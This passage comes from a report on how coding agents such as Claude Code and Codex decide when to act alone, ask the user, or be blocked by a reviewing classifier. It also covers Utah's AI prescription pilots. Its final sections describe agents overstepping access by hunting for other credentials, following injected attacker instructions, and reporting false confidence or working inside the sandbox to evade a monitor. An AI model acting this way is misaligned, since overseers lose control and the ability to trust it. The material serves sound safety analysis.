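Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python". A Python script can delete files or send them to someone else, so a user who writes this rule after approving a few harmless scripts also allows harmful ones. The user generalizes too far from a few cases, much as Friday did from a few meetings.

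According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule forbidding a tool applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Friday's users could set similar constraints, which no expected benefit could override.

### A second model that judges the risk

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with a check by another language model. Each action goes through these steps:

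1. If the action is on a fixed list of safe ones, such as reading a file, or fits a narrow rule the user has written, it goes ahead.
2. If it only edits files inside the project folder, it also goes ahead, because the user can review and undo the change later.
3. Otherwise, a classifier decides quickly whether to block it. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check blocks the action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

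The project-folder step applies the same logic as LookOut's draft appointments, which the user could easily correct. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the rest, including the agent's explanations, so that an agent couldn't influence the classifier with a plausible excuse. As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

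Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorized actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

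Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 20 of them are dangerous. At these rates, it would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier is right about more than 99% of actions. If every block led to a question, the user would soon learn to approve them all.

When an action is blocked, both companies therefore first tell the agent to find a safer way to do the task. The comparison between acting, asking and doing nothing did not include this option. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it in Codex with 10,000 actions. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they need no approval. A reviewing model checks the other 720 and rejects 7. The agent finds another way in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. Coverage is 99.97%, whereas in manual mode the user would have had to answer 720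 questions.

Repeated rejections lead to a handover. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's work after three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. In a long session, needless blocks alone can reach Claude Code's limit of 20. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, this will happen after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Codex's limit of 10 doesn't accumulate old mistakes because it covers only the last 50 reviews.

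When Claude Code runs without a user interface, nobody is there to ask, so the software ends the run when it reaches its limit. Friday instead made the decision itself after five minutes without a reply. Ending the run wastes some work, but it is much safer than Friday's approach when the decision is whether to delete something.

### Do people catch more than the classifier?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Nearly all the actions may be harmless, or users may have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was about.

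The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, while the reverse happened in only 6. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

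The testers were not working on their own code, and people may be more careful when a careless approval could destroy something they care about. The result also shows how often auto mode stops dangerous commands, but not how often it stops harmless ones. Still, neither point seems likely to reverse such a large gap.

Data from real sessions point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

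Neither comparison is with a person who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic's engineers concede that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for such a user, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why past approvals are poor training data

Friday learned from a check-box when its user would let it act alone. A coding agent could learn the same thing from far more data. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. At 100 prompts a day, if the developer always approves a command that makes up a tenth of them, the agent would have 59 straight approvals within six working days, enough to establish 95% reliability.

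The approvals contain little information about which commands are safe. In the experiment, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands overall, and about 95% late in a session. An agent that learned from the late approvals and acted alone whenever it predicted a chance of approval above 90% would run dangerous commands as well as harmless ones without asking, and more records of this kind would only make it more confident.

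Current products make little use of past approvals. A Claude Code user can click "don't ask again" for shell commands, but this grants a standing permission rather than a prediction based on the user's past decisions. If a Codex user overrides a rejection, the override covers that exact action for one retry, and the reviewing model can still refuse it. Friday relearned its rules every time its user answered, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes these agents relearning permission rules from a log of approvals.

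Earlier approvals can also mislead a classifier that was never trained on them. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent overwrote the shared history. In others, the user had approved something similar before, but as Anthropic notes, "one approval isn't a pattern". Friday's check-box for "similar situations" had the same weakness.

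The plans that Claude Code shows its users before it starts may be a better source of examples. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some rejections are probably requests for changes, but those are useful too. Plans concern what users want, which they know better than the agent does, but many users can't judge what a command will do, as permission prompts often require.

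### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers built on Anthropic's models. According to a summary of the paper by the software company Cosmic, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

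Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to Anthropic, this is because new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for competence-aware robots, users move from approving proposals to watching with the power to override as they gain experience. Experienced users still leave the agent alone in more than 90% of steps, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

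Factors other than growing trust could explain this. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing a setting they never liked. People who dislike working with an autonomous agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Harder tasks don't get more human supervision. On Anthropic's developer platform, some form of human oversight applied to 87% of the actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks take many more steps, so people presumably can't follow each one. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. Someone who checks only at the end of such a stretch may find that an early mistake has affected everything after it.

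Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons one study found for these stops: offering a choice between approaches (35%), collecting diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%).

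This is the pattern an uncertainty trigger should produce, but it doesn't show that the questions came at the right moments. Harder tasks have more steps, and so more occasions to ask. The most common reason people interrupted was to supply missing technical context, at 32%. In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked and didn't.

### Measuring a language model's confidence

Unlike a nearest-case calendar agent, a language model has no list of stored cases from which to compute its confidence. Researchers estimate it in four main ways.

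One method uses the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, as KnowNo did with the letters of its multiple-choice question. This is fast, but it works poorly when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the model has just written "so the user must mean the local branches", the answer "local" is almost certain to follow, even if the model was uncertain before it began reasoning.

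The model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which works even with models whose probabilities are hidden. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and answers marked "90%" are right nine times in ten only if training happened to make the model's stated confidence accurate.

A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Suppose the agent drafts ten plans for cleaning up the branches, and six delete only local branches while four also delete shared ones. Its confidence that it should delete only local branches is 60%, and the disagreement shows that it should ask about the shared ones. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system measured its confidence this way, and the estimate was roughly accurate for the sentences it handed over. But this method only detects errors that vary from one answer to the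 next, and Phillips and colleagues found that some errors hardly vary.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier like the one Phillips and colleagues added to their estimates. A probe requires access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong, and it may fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

The four have no general ranking because accuracy varies so much with the task, as it did in Xu and colleagues' study. Most of these results also come from short questions and fairly small models, so they are a weak basis for predicting how well the leading models of late 2026 can detect their own limits, especially in hour-long tasks.

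### Why long tasks are harder

On a long task, an agent needs to judge how likely the whole result is to be right, and it can't do this just by looking at each step separately. Small risks add up over many steps, so an agent that is 99% sure of each step may never ask and still get the whole task wrong.

Multiplying the confidences helps only if the errors are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misunderstood the request, and that, given its reading, it is 99.9% sure of each of 50 steps. Multiplying the step confidences gives 95%, but the chance of a result the user wants is only about 0.8 × 95% = 76%. The misunderstanding doesn't lower the confidence of any step, because every step follows sensibly from the wrong reading.

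Comparing repeated attempts would reveal this kind of doubt if the attempts started from different readings of the task. However, repeating a 45-minute task ten times takes seven and a half hours of computing, and actions such as sending an email can't be repeated to measure confidence. Comparing ten short plans takes much less computing, but it misses problems that appear only after work begins, so an agent would have to repeat the comparison whenever it learned something that changed the plan.

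### Do agents ask when a request is unclear?

ClarEval tests whether coding agents find out what is missing from an unclear request. Its measures include the share of necessary questions an agent asks and the number of exchanges it needs to reach an understanding. Vaughan (2026) summarizes the benchmark's results in a blog post.

| Agent | Share of necessary questions asked | Average exchanges needed |
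|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75% | |
| GPT-5-Coder | | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | | 2.4 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 38% | |

Even an agent with the best coverage can easily miss a gap when a request has several. If it has an independent 75% chance of asking about each of three gaps, it asks about all three only 42% of the time. When agents guessed at the meaning of a term instead of asking, they failed in over 93% of cases.

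These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The weak correlation between performance with a single exchange and with several exchanges is probably a more lasting result. It was only 0.32, so one explains about a tenth of the variation in the other. Vaughan concludes that writing code from a clear specification and clarifying an unclear one are distinct skills. If so, better coding models won't automatically ask better questions, and developers have to train and test that ability separately.

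Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure, according to Darwin AI. The figures on how often Claude Code stops don't isolate the effect of this training because they include no version of the model trained without it.

Developers who train an agent to ask also need to test it on clear requests, where it should ask no questions. If they measured only the share of necessary questions it asks, an agent that questioned every detail would score 100% while leaving most of the work to its user.

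### Takeover by count: prescriptions in Utah

An AI system can also take over decisions on a schedule, without estimating its confidence in any of them. As Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the state approved a system from the company Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them:

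1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterward every day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample every week.

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) expresses the same limits as numbers of prescriptions. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor. For other patients, the system analyzes facial photos and structured clinical data, then picks one of several preapproved treatments, none of which is oral.

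This schedule ends prior approval for all eligible patients at the same point, however rare their cases are. If 2% of patients have a feature that the system handles badly, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 has it. An agent that learned from the physicians' decisions would instead keep asking about the kinds of cases it didn't yet predict well, so a common case might need no approval after 60 patients while a rare one still needed it after 600.

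The schedule also has advantages. Patients, physicians and regulators know in advance when supervision will loosen, and a badly calibrated system can't gain more autonomy by overstating its confidence. It is also easy to check whether the company has followed the schedule.

If physicians approved all of the first 100 prescriptions, the sample-size calculation would support an approval rate of at least 97%, and approval of all of the first 500 would support at least 99.4%. That may be enough for acne creams, but it would not rule out a rare, serious harm. A reaction that affects one patient in 500 has an 82% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

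Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. If that meant 96 of 100 cases, the lower bound would be 91%. Agreement could also overstate accuracy if the clinicians saw each recommendation before deciding for themselves, since people tend to approve what they are shown.

The published stages depend on numbers of patients, but the company's safety protocol may add conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes that protocol binding for the twelve-month pilot. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the system's output. The company therefore has a reason to consider harm to patients when it decides how cautious the system should be, whereas Friday's users had no such reason to consider the colleagues their agents kept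 waiting.

Another pilot in Utah adds a trigger based on uncertainty. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 190 common drugs. Painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs are excluded (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). State rules require the AI to pass cases with conflicting information to a physician (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). Patients and pharmacists can also request a physician's review, which helps when the AI doesn't recognize that a case is unusual.

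### Agents that are sure and wrong

The main limit of an uncertainty trigger is that it does nothing when the agent is confident and wrong, or when the agent's aims differ from the user's. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and asks the user first whenever its confidence is below 90%. It asks before about 50 actions, half of which would have been wrong. Of the 950 it takes alone at 99% confidence, about 10 are wrong. To catch those 10, the user would have to raise the threshold above 99% and answer all 1,000 questions.

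Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action, and none of them has to involve any doubt:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would allow. In one incident, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching the computer for other access keys.
- It makes an honest mistake, such as deleting a database it believes is only for testing.
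- It follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file.
- It pursues a goal of its own.

Whether an agent's confidence estimate can prevent overeager actions depends heavily on what it estimates. The agent looking for access keys may have been 95% sure, correctly, that another key would work. If it had instead estimated the probability that its user would approve of the search, which is how a calendar agent defines confidence, its estimate should have been much lower. Better estimates of approval could prevent some overeager actions. They would not help with the database, because the user would approve of deleting one that was only for testing.

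An agent with its own goal poses a different problem, because it may correctly predict that the user would object and go ahead anyway. If handover depends on the agent's stated confidence, the agent can also avoid it by reporting high confidence. Knowing the user's wishes more accurately doesn't make such an agent safer, and could make it better at avoiding detection.

Checking actions for risk covers some of these cases, because a separate model can block a dangerous deletion however sure the agent is. In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of those that followed an attacker's instructions to run code remotely or send data out. But a risk check can stop only actions that look dangerous. Auto-review considers only requests to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately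 hides its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where no one reviews its actions. Trębacz and colleagues recommend further checks against such models, including monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it acts.
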